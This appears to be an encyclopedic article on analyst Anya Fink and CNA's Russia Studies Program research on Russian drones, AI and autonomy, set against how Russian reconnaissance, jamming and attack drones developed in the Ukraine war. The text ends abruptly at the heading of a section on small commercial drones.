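# Anya Fink on Russia's drones and autonomous weapons in the Ukraine war

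## Who Anya Fink is and what she has published on Russian drones

Anya Loukianova Fink is an American analyst of Russian military strategy and nuclear weapons. When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, she worked in the Russia Studies Program at CNA, a US research organisation that advises the Pentagon and other federal agencies. Drones, or uncrewed systems, soon became central to the fighting. They are air, land or sea vehicles with no one aboard, and they either steer themselves or are steered by an operator. Both armies used them to find artillery targets and to attack directly, while electronic warfare units tried to jam the radio signals most of them depend on.

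Fink's team had been following Russian drones, artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy since well before the invasion. (Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as navigating or following a target, without an operator controlling it at that moment.) Its publications record what well-informed outsiders expected of Russian military technology, expectations the war has since tested. Fink's own part in this work is easy to overstate. She signed some of it, alone or with others, but much of the rest is unsigned, and her colleague Samuel Bendett has provided most of the program's public commentary on drones.

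### From nuclear weapons to military AI

Fink worked on nuclear weapons before she turned to Russian drones. She earned her doctorate at the University of Maryland in 2016, according to the University of Maryland School of Public Policy's *Experts in Residence* page. According to the European Leadership Network's *Dr Anya Loukianova Fink* page, she is a native Russian speaker who held jobs in nuclear security and missile proliferation before spending a year as a fellow at the research organisation RAND, where she studied what Russian officers write about the escalation of conflicts. After RAND she spent time in the office of US Senator Joe Donnelly, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Anya Loukianova Fink* page records.

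At CNA she kept to deterrence and Russian military thought. In 2020 she wrote a report with Michael Kofman and Jeffrey Edmonds on how Russia plans to manage escalation. CISSM, the University of Maryland's centre for international security studies, lists a publication she wrote with Olga Oliker on Russia's nuclear weapons. According to CISSM, she held a research post there from 2009 to 2023 alongside her other jobs.

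Fink now works for the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of the US Congress. Her earliest dated work there is a 2024 paper, *U.S. extended deterrence and regional nuclear capabilities*. She signed the 10 December 2025 version of the service's *Congressional Commission on the U.S. Strategic Posture* (2025) as "Analyst in U.S. Defense Policy". She signed its *Defense Primer* (2026), a survey of American nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers dated 1 April 2026, with the same title. It is uncertain exactly when she left CNA, but the 2024 paper indicates that she had moved by the end of that year, so a good part of the drone war took place after she left the CNA team that was following it.

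### Who wrote what

Fink's largest publication, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), came out in May 2021, before the invasion. It maps the laws, money, universities, companies and weapons programs behind Russian AI. Fink is the third of eight authors; the others are Edmonds, Bendett, Mary Chesnut, Dmitry Gorenburg, Kofman, Kasey Stricklin and Julian Waller. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center sponsored the study, and Hildebrandt (2021), who reviewed it for a German journal, lists the same authors and sponsor. The table of contents doesn't credit chapters to individuals, so every statement in the report has to be attributed to all eight. Fink was more than a nominal author, though, since CNA's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, listed her, Edmonds and Bendett as the people to contact.

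Her one solo publication on military AI, *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink 2021), followed on 8 November 2021. The NATO Defense College, the alliance's staff college in Rome, published it in its Russian Studies Series. It reviews a seven-page article by a Russian general, and a footnote states that the views are her own and not CNA's.

In April 2022, two months into the war, Fink co-wrote a CNA paper, *A Technological Divorce*, on what sanctions would do to Russia's technology sector. She discussed the subject again on 29 July 2022 in *AI-chemy 2*, an episode of CNA's podcast *AI with AI*. CNA's description of the episode mentions sanctions, technology and AI, but not drones.

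The program also published unsigned work. Its newsletter, CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia*, came out every two weeks and in wartime also covered the Orlan-10, Russia's most used fixed-wing reconnaissance drone early in the war. The cover of issue 23 (8 October 2021) credits only "The Russia Studies Program". On 19 September 2022, CNA published a short reflection by analysts who had worked on the 2021 report. Fink may well have been one of them, but nothing in the reflection can be credited to her individually.

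Signed commentary on drones is mostly Bendett's. He wrote the press articles that CNA listed with the 2021 project, among them one on the future of Russian drone swarms. He was still at it in August 2026, when he discussed the war on the *Drone Wars Podcast*, an appearance announced in CNAS's *Russia Technology Expert Says Ukraine's Drone War Erased the Front Line* (2026). (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank where he also holds a post.)

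No statement under Fink's own name has come to light on the Orlan-10, the Lancet, the Shahed, FPV ("first-person view") drones or battlefield jamming. The Lancet is a loitering munition, which circles over an area and then destroys itself on a target. The Shahed is an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone. An operator flies an FPV drone into a target while watching through its camera. The 2021 report briefly mentions the Orlan-10 and the Lancet, but it has eight authors and predates the invasion. A remark in an interview or panel discussion could still surface, since spoken comments are hard to search. A quotation about the Lancet attributed to Fink probably comes from Bendett or an unsigned newsletter.

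### Automation and "intellectualization"

Scholars do cite Fink for a distinction she took from an article she reviewed by V. M. Burenok, a major general in the reserve. Burenok heads the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences and used to run the Defence Ministry institute that studies which weapons Russia should develop and buy. He was well known in Fink's field because a decade earlier he had led research on using precision strikes to control escalation. His article appeared in April 2021 in *Military Thought*, the main journal of the Russian General Staff. Fink thought it worth reviewing because she judged that Russia had plenty of "breathless media coverage" of AI weapons and very little serious analysis.

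Burenok complained that Russian journalists and officers call almost anything with a simple control program "artificial intelligence". He distinguished automation (*avtomatizatsiya*) from "intellectualization" (*intellektualizatsiya*). An automated machine follows rules its designers wrote in advance, however elaborate. An intellectualized one can make decisions under serious uncertainty, using incomplete and mixed information, as the situation keeps changing. To count as intellectualized, it must also adapt and teach itself, to the point of rewriting its own software for circumstances that no algorithm covered. It does not need a person's range of abilities, because Burenok expected military AI to do narrow jobs and thought building a machine with that range would be a waste of money.

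Fink's review gives no example of a weapon, but two mines in the 2021 CNA report illustrate the difference. The POM-3 is a Russian landmine with a seismic sensor that it pushes into the ground. An algorithm compares the vibrations of footsteps with known patterns, and if they match a soldier's, the mine throws its warhead a metre or more into the air and detonates it. The manufacturer has claimed that the mine can tell a soldier from a farmer. Edmonds and colleagues doubted this and pointed out that sea mines have long used recorded ship signatures in the same way. Matching signals to known patterns like this is automation under Burenok's definition.

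If the Russian press described it correctly, "Surface", a Russian naval minefield, would count as "intellectual" because its mines learn. They supposedly organise themselves once in the water, learn from the magnetic and acoustic signatures of passing ships, and accept orders such as ignoring minesweepers and waiting for landing craft. The evidence for the learning is a handful of articles in Russian news outlets.

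These terms are less settled than Burenok's scheme suggests. Edmonds and colleagues found no official Russian definition of "intellectualization". In one military journal, the word meant AI that performs creative work normally reserved for people. In a description from 2008, it meant systems in which human experts store their knowledge in a database beforehand, which is much closer to what Burenok calls automation. A Russian official who announces the "intellectualization" of a weapon may mean either.

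Burenok also thought it easier to build algorithms into a weapon than into a headquarters, because a weapon has a limited task. In his view, a commander never faces the same situation twice, so no set of rules can cover his decisions, and automation can only prepare the information for him. Burenok expected AI to steer swarms of drones against enemy equipment before long. Fink reported this forecast without endorsing or disputing it, and it is about as close as her solo work comes to discussing drones.

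Fink's own assessment was cautious. Burenok had named five unsolved problems: turning political and military knowledge into a form machines can use, modelling human reasoning, conversing in ordinary language under fire, planning combat from many kinds of data, and training systems while they operate. (The conversation problem looked harder in 2021 than it does now.) Fink called the list daunting and expected the problems to take much time and scientific effort to solve. She noted that Burenok had avoided comparing Russian programs with American ones, and added that Russia's civilian AI sector was behind those of the United States and China. She concluded that the Russian military was "gradually progressing".

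### The 2021 forecast

The CNA report, which had eight authors, was bolder. It warned against both dismissing Russia and fearing that it would suddenly produce an AI weapon that gave it a decisive advantage over the United States. It argued that Russia lacked the technological base for breakthroughs in AI but could follow closely behind the leaders and benefit from their advances. It also credited Russia with "the potential for being a global leader in AI-weaponization".

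The authors base that last claim on an analogy with the internet. Russia did little of the basic research behind the internet but became a leader in using it as a weapon, so it might do the same with AI. A footnote credits the comparison to Gregory Allen, an official at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which had commissioned the report. The authors also quote at length from an interview with Sergey Levine, a Russian-born AI researcher at Berkeley, who said he would be very surprised by a major breakthrough from a laboratory cut off from the wider scientific community. His comment supports the prediction of no breakthroughs but has no bearing on whether Russia could turn other people's AI into weapons.

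The analogy also has an obvious weakness, because a hacking operation needs skilled people and ordinary computers, while autonomous drones need factories that can produce them in quantity, with the right chips. The same report contains some of the best evidence for this objection. Edmonds and colleagues described a defence industry that builds good prototypes but struggles to mass-produce them, often because a single supplier fails to deliver an essential component. As a result, about 250 billion roubles of advance payments went unused each year. Funding for civilian AI was also shrinking. In 2019 the bank Sber, which drafted the government's plan for the technology, put the need at 392 billion roubles through 2024. By December 2020 the government was talking of 86.5 billion, with less than a third of that from the federal budget.

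The authors reported that Russia had more than 2,000 drones, about 1,500 of them with the ground forces, and had flown over 23,000 drone missions in Syria by July 2018. Almost all of these missions were for reconnaissance, and Russia had no proper strike drone in Syria to attack the targets they found. Azerbaijan's victory over Armenian forces in 2020, with armed drones and loitering munitions, had alarmed the Russian Defence Ministry and made it want such weapons, and Russia had tested the Lancet loitering munition in Syria. Human operators still controlled Russian military drones at every stage of flight.

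Russian leaders also had not agreed on how much autonomy to allow. Vladimir Putin said that AI would never replace people and called such systems "faithful assistants". Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of the General Staff's academy, thought the move from human control to greater autonomy was inevitable. Edmonds and colleagues found no one in the Russian debate who had worked out where human control should stop.

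Events could contradict the predictions of "no breakthroughs" and "close behind," but the "potential" to lead in weaponization has no date or measure, so almost any outcome is compatible with it.

### Reading Russia from open sources

The program used published Russian sources. For the 2021 report, the team collected laws, official statements, manufacturers' product information, conference proceedings and military journals, mostly in Russian. The military chapter, which covers the drones, relied more on Russian news reports than the chapter on government, which could draw on official documents.

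This kind of reading is useful for studying intentions and institutions. It can show which office the Defence Ministry has set up, who is paying for what, and what generals consider it acceptable to argue in the General Staff's own journal. It is much less useful for judging whether a machine works. Edmonds and colleagues admitted that many of the people they were reading did not necessarily understand AI. They consulted CNA's specialists on the technology but said they were not offering a technical review.

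In September 2020 the state news agency TASS reported that a "swarm" of drones had taken part in Kavkaz-2020, a major Russian exercise. Strictly, a swarm is a group of robots that solve a task collectively. Edmonds and colleagues could establish only that the army had pooled several types of drone, including the Orlan-10, in one group. They did not know how many drones there were or whether they coordinated with one another. They used the report only to show that the Russian military wanted swarms.

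Missing evidence is even harder to interpret. Edmonds and colleagues noticed that Russian authors wrote little about AI in cyber operations, and suggested secrecy as one reason. In its September 2022 reflection, CNA reported that open sources had shown no Russian use of AI in Ukraine, but acknowledged that AI has few visible signs. Photographs of a wrecked drone can show its camera, its engine and the origin of its chips, but usually not whether its software was following the target by itself when the drone crashed.

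## Reconnaissance drones, artillery and jamming

A month into the invasion, CNA's analysts could not tell whether Russia was using drones to direct its artillery in Ukraine, although Russian units had practised this for years. In the program's unsigned newsletter of 21 March 2022, they wrote that Russian drones had seemed scarce at first but that more were now appearing, some of them as wreckage. By the issue of 8 August 2022, they were describing drone-directed fire as standard practice in both armies.

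### The reconnaissance-fire contour

Russian officers call the method a reconnaissance-fire contour. It links sensors, communications and guns so that shells land soon after someone spots a target. A reconnaissance-strike contour does the same with longer-range weapons. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans trace both ideas to the Soviet General Staff of the 1980s in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. In Russian theory, reconnaissance-fire covers targets up to about 40 kilometres behind the enemy's front line, and reconnaissance-strike covers those further back. Russian units in eastern Ukraine in 2014 and 2015 routinely hit Ukrainian troops within minutes of finding them, but the battlefield was small enough for them to saturate with surveillance.

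The program's August newsletter described the contour in use in a much bigger war. An Orlan-10, which has a range of up to 120 kilometres, finds a target, and its crew sends the coordinates to an artillery unit. The coordinates may pass through Strelets, a network of rugged tablet computers that soldiers use to plot targets on a shared map. The unit fires its guns or rocket launchers, then usually moves before Ukrainian forces can find it.

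The program's best example was a video from early July 2022 of an Uragan, a 220-millimetre rocket launcher. An Orlan-10 crew supplied the target, and the strike came no more than five minutes after the coordinates were sent. The program did not report what link the two crews used. It mentioned Strelets only in its account of a drill in the mountains of Chechnya, where howitzers and Grad rocket launchers carried out about 70 strikes.

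The five-minute figure needs some care because it rests on footage released by Russia's Defence Ministry, which, as the program pointed out, published such videos to keep up support for the war. The ministry therefore had no reason to show strikes that took an hour or missed. The figure also leaves out the time the drone crew spent searching for the target, recognising it and working out where it was.

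Other evidence suggests that the figure was possible but not typical. In *Russia Struggling To Integrate Its Most Effective Unmanned System*, an article for the US Army's training command, Battersby (2024) reported that an Orlan-10 let Russian gunners fire accurately as little as three minutes after identifying a Ukrainian position. Without one, they could take up to 20 minutes, according to Ukrainian sources. Accounts from Ukrainian soldiers in the spring and summer of 2022 vary far more. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite one battery that came under drone-directed fire while still setting up, and other soldiers who remembered nearly three hours passing between detection and shelling.

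The videos also showed little of how much ammunition Russia was using. Ukrainian soldiers recalled 10 to 20 incoming rounds for every one they could fire back, and a journalist saw 480 Grad rockets land on a single position. Russian gunners used the Orlan-10 to find targets but still relied on heavy fire to destroy them. For precision they had the Krasnopol, a shell that homes in on a laser spot. The laser equipment required the larger Orlan-30, and cloud could hide the spot from the shell.

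### Where the chain broke

In its September 2022 reflection, the program said Russia had used these contours with "some effectiveness". It added that Ukrainian defences were destroying many of the reconnaissance drones, which left gaps in aerial coverage. It also thought the losses had exposed a shortage of long-range armed drones.

In *Russian Military Autonomy in Ukraine*, a CNA paper from July 2022, Bendett and Edmonds judged that Ukraine was shooting down the Orlan-10 more often than any other Russian drone. They based this on the many photographs of wrecks on social media and gave no total. The Orlan-10 was Russia's most common drone, so it would probably appear most often in such photographs even if it were no easier to hit than the others, and the photographs don't show that it was poorly designed. Bendett and Edmonds thought it was cheap, easy to operate and effective. They also described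 a version that carries four small explosive shells, though they found little evidence of its use in combat, and another that serves as the airborne part of the Leer-3 jamming system.

They wondered whether Russian industry could replace the losses, given the foreign parts inside each Orlan, but it evidently could. In July 2023 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that supplies of the Orlan-10 and Orlan-30 had grown 53-fold. He may have exaggerated, but Orlans were still flying deep behind Ukrainian lines two years later.

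The link between drones and guns was a separate weakness. Battersby reported that, as of May 2023, few Russian units in Ukraine used Strelets, because there were not enough sets, soldiers had configured some of them wrongly and operators lacked training. Drone crews could not directly share what they saw with the centres controlling the guns. RUSI's *Meatgrinder*, a report from the same month, called Strelets the key system behind Russia's increasingly coordinated fire. The two accounts seem to conflict, but Battersby cites *Meatgrinder* for the shortage, so most likely units with Strelets fired quickly and many units did not have it.

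### What jamming does to a drone

Most drones depend on two sets of radio signals. The control link carries the operator's commands to the drone and usually brings its video back. Satellite navigation, such as the American GPS or the Russian GLONASS, tells the drone where it is. A jammer broadcasts on the same frequencies so that the drone's receiver can't pick out the real signal. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer compares the control link to a song. The officer says a jammer can crudely drown it out with a bigger speaker, but it works better to play another rapper at the same speed, so that the listener can't separate the words.

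Depending on its programming, a jammed drone may fly on or turn back towards the last place where it had a stable signal. By switching its jammer on and off, the officer's unit can keep a drone that turns back circling until it runs out of fuel. Spoofing replaces the real signal with a false one. For a time the same unit could pose as a Russian operator and order a drone to reconnect. The drone then dropped its real link, failed to find a new one and fell.

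Satellite jamming or spoofing can make a spotter drone useless without crashing it. According to Battersby, Russian crews typically work out a target's position from the drone's own flight data or from nearby landmarks. If the drone has a false position and the crew has no landmark to check it against, the guns will probably fire at the wrong place.

Jamming can cut off its own side's radios and drones, and a powerful transmitter gives away its position to the enemy.

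### The missing rifles

Those drawbacks help to explain why Russian electronic warfare, which many analysts had expected to dominate, played little part in the first weeks of the invasion. Five months into the war, Bryan Clark argued in *The Fall and Rise of Russian Electronic Warfare* that jamming would have silenced Russian radios too, because Russian columns were advancing along several routes with Ukrainian troops in between. The columns were also moving, and the largest jammers have to stay in one place. Once the fighting settled along a clearer front in the Donbas, Russian units began to jam the GPS signals used by Ukrainian drones, from the large Turkish Bayraktar TB2 to the small Chinese Mavic. Bendett and Edmonds described early Russian coverage as "spotty or nonexistent" in places and cited reports from June 2022 that it had grown stronger.

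Russian troops also lacked hand-held jammers, which CNA's analysts found strange because the troops had met small armed drones in Syria, Russian companies had built anti-drone "rifles" in response, and the army had trained with them. Yet the August newsletter recorded that the Defence Ministry did not show such weapons in Ukraine until July 2022, when it showed two, the Stupor and the LPD-801. The Stupor sends separate pulses against a drone's control and navigation channels and has a range of two kilometres. The LPD-801 weighs about 3.5 kilograms, has a range of 1.5 kilometres and blocks GPS, GLONASS, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals. TASS reported that it worked well because many Ukrainian drones were home-made and had little protection against jamming.

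Clark's explanation doesn't fit these rifles, because a soldier can carry one anywhere and point it at a single drone. A shortage seems more likely, although the program offered no cause and did not know how many rifles had reached the front. Even a good supply would have solved only part of the problem, because troops were using Mavics over distances of up to five kilometres and a Stupor operator needs a direct line of sight to the drone.

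The program also reported that Russian jammers and other counter-drone systems did not cover the whole front and that Ukrainian forces were exploiting the gaps. This assessment was soon out of date. By May 2023, RUSI estimated that Russia had roughly one major electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front, used mostly against drones. Ukraine was then losing about 10,000 drones a month, though jamming may not have caused all of the losses.

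### The proposals in *Voennaya Mysl*

In 2022 *Voennaya Mysl* (*Military Thought*) published a proposal by two Russian military scientists, Lieutenant General Eryomin and Colonel Chyornyi. According to CNA's analysts, the two men admitted that the fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine had shown that drones were a serious threat to ground forces and that Russia's existing methods against them were inadequate.

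Under "Single Observer", other troops would join the regular air defence units in constantly watching for air attack. "Solid Field" would concentrate radars for low-flying targets along the most likely approaches to provide continuous coverage. An "Air Defense-EW Barrier" would combine jamming with gun and missile fire on those approaches, while mobile anti-aircraft units moved to meet incoming drones. Further missile units would surround critically important sites. "Unified Defense" would give all these forces shared intelligence and a single control system, because the authors thought scattered units could not beat drones on their own.

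Much of this still looks sensible. According to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*, officials, manufacturers and researchers in several countries now agree that a defence against drones needs varied sensors, cheap weapons and software to connect them. The 2022 proposals, at least in CNA's summary, cover the sensors and the connections but not the need for cheap weapons. An anti-aircraft missile can cost far more than the drone it destroys, and an army that relies on such missiles will run short of them.

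"Solid Field" also relies heavily on radar. Small drones fly so low that even a radar on a tower may detect them only within a few kilometres, and radar is almost useless against FPV drones. Near the front, a radar's emissions make it a target. Later Russian writing has moved towards cheaper defences. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe one in which all branches of the army take part, using networks of sensors and less expensive short-range interceptors, and cite a 2024 article by Burenok among their sources.

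Russia has been slow to put this into practice. In 2026 Andrei Belousov, Shoigu's successor as defence minister, was still promising to complete an "integrated, layered" air defence against drones by November. Meduza noted that Ukraine had already built a system on the same principles and still could not protect its troops or rear areas.

### Deeper reconnaissance and the hunt for drone crews

The gaps in Russian aerial coverage that the program saw in 2022 have narrowed a good deal. By the summer of 2025, Orlans could fly up to 120 kilometres behind the front and stay up for about 10 hours, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025). Crews extended their reach by using one Orlan to relay signals to another, and reportedly scouted an airfield near Myrhorod, 140 kilometres from the Russian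 border, this way before missiles struck it. The institute counted at least seven precise missile strikes since late 2024 on training grounds, troop gatherings and other military sites, all aided by reconnaissance drones. Smaller attack drones were hitting trucks on the supply roads behind the front, so some Ukrainian soldiers had to carry supplies forward on foot.

Kofman and colleagues at CNA wrote in 2021 that reconnaissance-fire and reconnaissance-strike would probably merge as Russian weapons gained range and accuracy. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans find that the two have become less distinct, and that Russia has kept its massed artillery and uses precise weapons alongside it.

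Losses of reconnaissance drones remain a problem for Russia, although the threat to them has changed. Ukraine now attacks them with interceptor drones that cost $300 to $500 each. Meduza calls destroying reconnaissance drones the best defence against the whole drone threat, because most cheap attack drones can't find targets on their own.

Jamming has become less reliable. Ukraine's truck-mounted jammers were becoming less effective by 2025 because Russian FPV drones used a wider range of frequencies, and jamming doesn't affect the control link of a drone steered through a fibre-optic cable. Russia also attacks the jammers. Its Rubicon Centre, an elite drone unit, hunts Ukrainian drone crews, radars and electronic warfare equipment up to 40 kilometres behind the front, and probably finds hidden crews by the signals from their antennas. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite a report that it destroyed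 70% of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade. In August 2022 CNA's analysts had written that each side was trying to find, jam or destroy the other's drones, but they did not foresee how much the drones' operators would be targeted.

Even so, both armies still use jamming. In July 2026, Ukrainian drone commanders and pilots described powerful new Russian jammers aimed at Starlink, the satellite internet service that guides many of Ukraine's longer-range attack drones (Arab News, *Russia tries to jam Musk's Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones*, 2026). A Ukrainian presidential adviser said Ukrainian jamming was forcing Russian drones over Kyiv to choose targets with their on-board systems (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*, 2026).

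Better reconnaissance has not given Russia a breakthrough on the ground. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans conclude that its forces are increasingly able to suppress Ukrainian defences but lack the skilled, mobile troops to exploit the openings. Around Kupiansk, Russian soldiers who slipped through the Ukrainian lines often ended up surrounded.

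## Attack drones: Iranian designs, the Lancet and small commercial drones

In its September 2022 reflection, CNA's Russia program thought Russia's reported approach to Iran exposed "fundamental problems with acquiring combat-useful drones", which sanctions would probably prolong. It also expected small commercial drones, such as the Chinese-made DJI Mavic, to have a lasting effect on how the Russian military uses and trains with drones. Volunteers were then buying many of these drones for the troops and teaching soldiers to fly them.

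Russia has overcome its drone shortage and now builds thousands of long-range attack drones a month, though its factories still depend on foreign designs and parts. Small drones adapted from civilian models have become one of the army's main weapons.

### What CNA expected and what appeared

Edmonds and Bendett (2023), in *Russia's Use of Uncrewed Systems in Ukraine*, checked the CNA team's pre-war research against a year of fighting. Their table covers 31 Russian air, land and sea systems that the team had judged to be under development. By March 2023, 17 of them had appeared in Ukraine, most of them reconnaissance drones. The other 14 included the Altius and the Okhotnik, two large combat drones that each existed only as a single test model, along with armed ground robots, undersea vehicles and swarm technology.

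Edmonds and Bendett found few surprises among the Russian models. But a "yes" in their table means only that a system appeared, perhaps in tiny numbers. The Forpost-R and the Orion, armed drones with a range of 250 kilometres, are both marked "yes", though Russia probably had no more than several dozen of them. After some early attacks, it seems to have used them only for reconnaissance for fear of losing more.

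The table also leaves out how heavily Russia came to rely on foreign and commercial drones, which did surprise the two authors. It lists only Russian designs, so an analyst could have predicted every line correctly and still missed the Shahed and the Mavic.

Pessimism about Russian industry was reasonable at the time. In September 2022 the Defence Ministry admitted that most Russian-made drones did not meet its requirements, and blamed weak electronics and manufacturing. A Russian technology official said in an interview that the hardest step was going from test samples to mass production. CNA's 2021 report had found much the same problem across the defence industry.

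### From Iranian imports to Russian factories

By the end of September 2022, Russian forces were attacking Ukraine with two Iranian loitering munitions, the Shahed-136 and the smaller Shahed-131, under the names Geran-2 and Geran-1. Some early strikes hit Ukrainian artillery. In the Kharkiv region the drones reportedly flew in pairs, one aimed at a radar and the other at the guns. Russia soon used them mainly against power stations and other civilian infrastructure.

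To explain those strikes, Edmonds and Bendett drew on a 2021 CNA report about Russian strategy, on which Fink was the second of six authors. It describes operations in which Russia damages an enemy's most important military and economic targets until the enemy decides to stop fighting. Russian planners mostly expected to do this just before a war or at its start, but the Shahed campaign began seven months into the war. The report is the closest Fink's signed work comes to the Shahed, and she and her co-authors wrote it before Russia had the drone.

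The Shahed only partly filled the gap that the program had described. An Orion can search for a target, attack it and return, whereas a Shahed in 2022 made a single flight to coordinates its crew had set before launch. It could therefore hit a substation but not a moving column. However, it cost only about $20,000, and Iran had learned to build it from imported civilian parts while under sanctions. Edmonds and Bendett suggested that Russia might want to follow Iran's example. They also noted reports of a planned factory at Yelabuga, in the Russian region of Tatarstan, that could make at least 6,000 drones, and wrote that mass production, if achieved, would ease several of Russia's shortages. This was a more open view than the program had taken six months earlier.

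According to Stepanenko, Trach and colleagues (2025) in *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025*, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia made 500 Shaheds a month in August 2024 and about 2,700 a month in June 2025, plus some 2,500 decoys. In October 2026 the same agency put the total at about 10,000 drones a month, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. Roughly 4,000 were jet-powered attack drones, 2,000 were ordinary Geran-2s, and the rest were decoys and reconnaissance drones. If these estimates are right, monthly output of attack drones grew twelvefold in a little over two years.

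Other estimates are lower. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said Russia makes up to 3,000 jet-powered Shaheds and about 700 of the newer Geran-5 a month, according to UNN's *рф щомісяця виробляє до 3 000 реактивних "Шахедів"*. RBC-Ukraine reported production of 2,000 jet drones a month and a stockpile of about 10,000 propeller-driven ones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*. Military intelligence estimated the whole stockpile at about 6,200.

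Leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, also point to a lower total. They describe a carbon-fibre plant that could add 28,000 drone bodies a year by 2029, a 78% increase (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia's secret drone math*). That implies a starting rate of about 36,000 a year, half the rate implied by military intelligence's October figures, although the planners may have started from an older number.

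Launch figures are a useful check, though they also come mostly from Ukraine. CSIS, a Washington think tank, counted about 15,000 drones launched in 2023 and 2024 combined, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysts record huge rise in Russian glide bomb, missile and drone strikes* (2025). CSIS's *Drone Saturation* dates the sharp rise to September 2024, when Russia was launching about 200 a week. By March 2025 it was launching more than 1,000 a week. Zaichenko's *Evolution of threat* puts the 2025 total at nearly 55,000 including decoys, five times the 2024 figure.

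Decoys inflate these totals. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports that only 3,065 of the 5,131 drones launched in December 2025 were strike drones. *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026) gives a figure of 6,473 Shahed-type drones for October 2026, apparently without decoys. If so, Russia doubled its use of real attack drones in ten months. If it was producing far fewer than 6,000 a month, it could not have sustained that rate for long without emptying its stores.

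### The changes of autumn 2026

Many of the new drones have jet engines. Russia launched 180 jet-powered drones in all of 2025 (Defence Blog, *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year*, 2026). It launched about 530 in August 2026 alone and more than 2,730 in September, according to Myronyshena (2026) in *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones*. In October, Ukraine intercepted 66% of jet-powered drones, 89% of propeller drones and about 75% overall, which implies that roughly 3,900 of that month's drones were jet-powered.

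The forecast in Myronyshena's headline, which was for November, came from Ukraine's prime minister and was probably too high. The pseudonymous analyst Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, counted 6,421 drones of all kinds in November, about 44% of them jet-powered. The count covers only night-time attacks, so it misses some launches. In one week late in the month, Ukraine stopped 77% of Russia's jet-powered drones and 255 got through, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. Russia must have launched about 1,100 that week, a rate of nearly 5,000 a month.

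The jets fly at 400 to 500 kilometres an hour, which leaves machine-gun crews little time to fire. Ukraine's reported success rate against them still rose from about 55% in September to 77% in that November week. These rates may be too high. Konrad Muzyka, a Polish military analyst, said in 2025 that he thought Ukraine was shooting down fewer drones than it reported, in a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished as *Russia made drone production a supreme priority. Now it swarms the skies*.

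Russian crews can now also steer some long-range drones by live video. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes a relay chain that starts at ground stations near the front or the border. Each drone carries a radio that passes signals on to other drones, so commands reach the attacking drone and video travels back. In footage that Russia released on 29 September 2026, a Geran-5 hits a Kyiv business centre. According to Beskrestnov, a second jet drone was circling nearly three kilometres above, relaying the signal and filming.

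A long-range drone whose operator can see and choose a target is much closer to what the program said Russia lacked in 2022, although it still destroys itself in the attack.

### What Russia still gets from abroad

Sanctions did not keep Russia short of useful drones, although the program expected them to. The program was more accurate about Russia's inability to supply itself. The Geran began as an Iranian design, and some of its engines are Chinese. Ukrainians have also found Chinese relay radios in Russian drones. In June 2025 a spokesman for Ukraine's foreign intelligence service called Russia's dependence on Chinese components critical for both long-range and small drones. He said Chinese manufacturers got around export controls by changing their names and using shell companies.

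Russia has since moved more of the production home. According to NV, the Alabuga industrial zone, where most production takes place, has expanded its assembly lines, and it moulds drone bodies and fits Russian avionics. But drones assembled in Russia can still need imported parts, so Russia's supply depends heavily on China's willingness to keep selling, and China has so far shown little sign of stopping.

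### The Lancet

The Lancet is harder to reconcile with the program's pessimism because it is a Russian design. Its manufacturer, Zala, unveiled it in 2019, and Russia had only a small number when it invaded Ukraine.

A Lancet crew works with at least one reconnaissance drone. Kofman (2024) describes the usual sequence in *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023*. An Orlan-10 or similar drone finds a target, and a Zala reconnaissance drone then goes up to watch it and guide the Lancet's operator. The crew launches the Lancet from a catapult, and the operator steers it into position and dives it into the target. The Lancet can be small and hard to detect because the reconnaissance drone searches from higher up. The larger version carries about three kilograms of explosive.

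Russian sources said in October 2022 that the army had used several hundred Lancets and KUBs, another loitering munition. In July 2023, Russian state television showed a Lancet factory in a disused shopping centre. Kofman judged that by mid-2023 the Lancet had become the main threat to Ukrainian artillery, against which Russia's unguided shells had done poorly. Open-source lists of equipment it had hit included Leopard tanks, dozens of Western howitzers and air defence launchers, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Russia's homegrown Lancet drone became so feared in Ukraine* (2023). That autumn, Lancets also destroyed two Ukrainian jets at an airfield about 65 kilometres from Russian-held territory.

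Those lists rely largely on videos posted by the Russian side. The lists record strikes but not launches, so they give no hit rate. Some Lancets got caught in trees. Others hit decoys or the nets and metal screens that Ukrainian crews put around their guns, and a warhead that goes off in a net usually does much less damage.

Kofman concluded more broadly that Ukraine's small companies and volunteers were better at inventing things, but that Russia's centralised system could quickly expand production once it had picked a weapon. His later work amounts to a substantial revision of the forecast in the 2022 reflection, which he had approved for release as the program's director.

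### From the Mavic to the FPV drone

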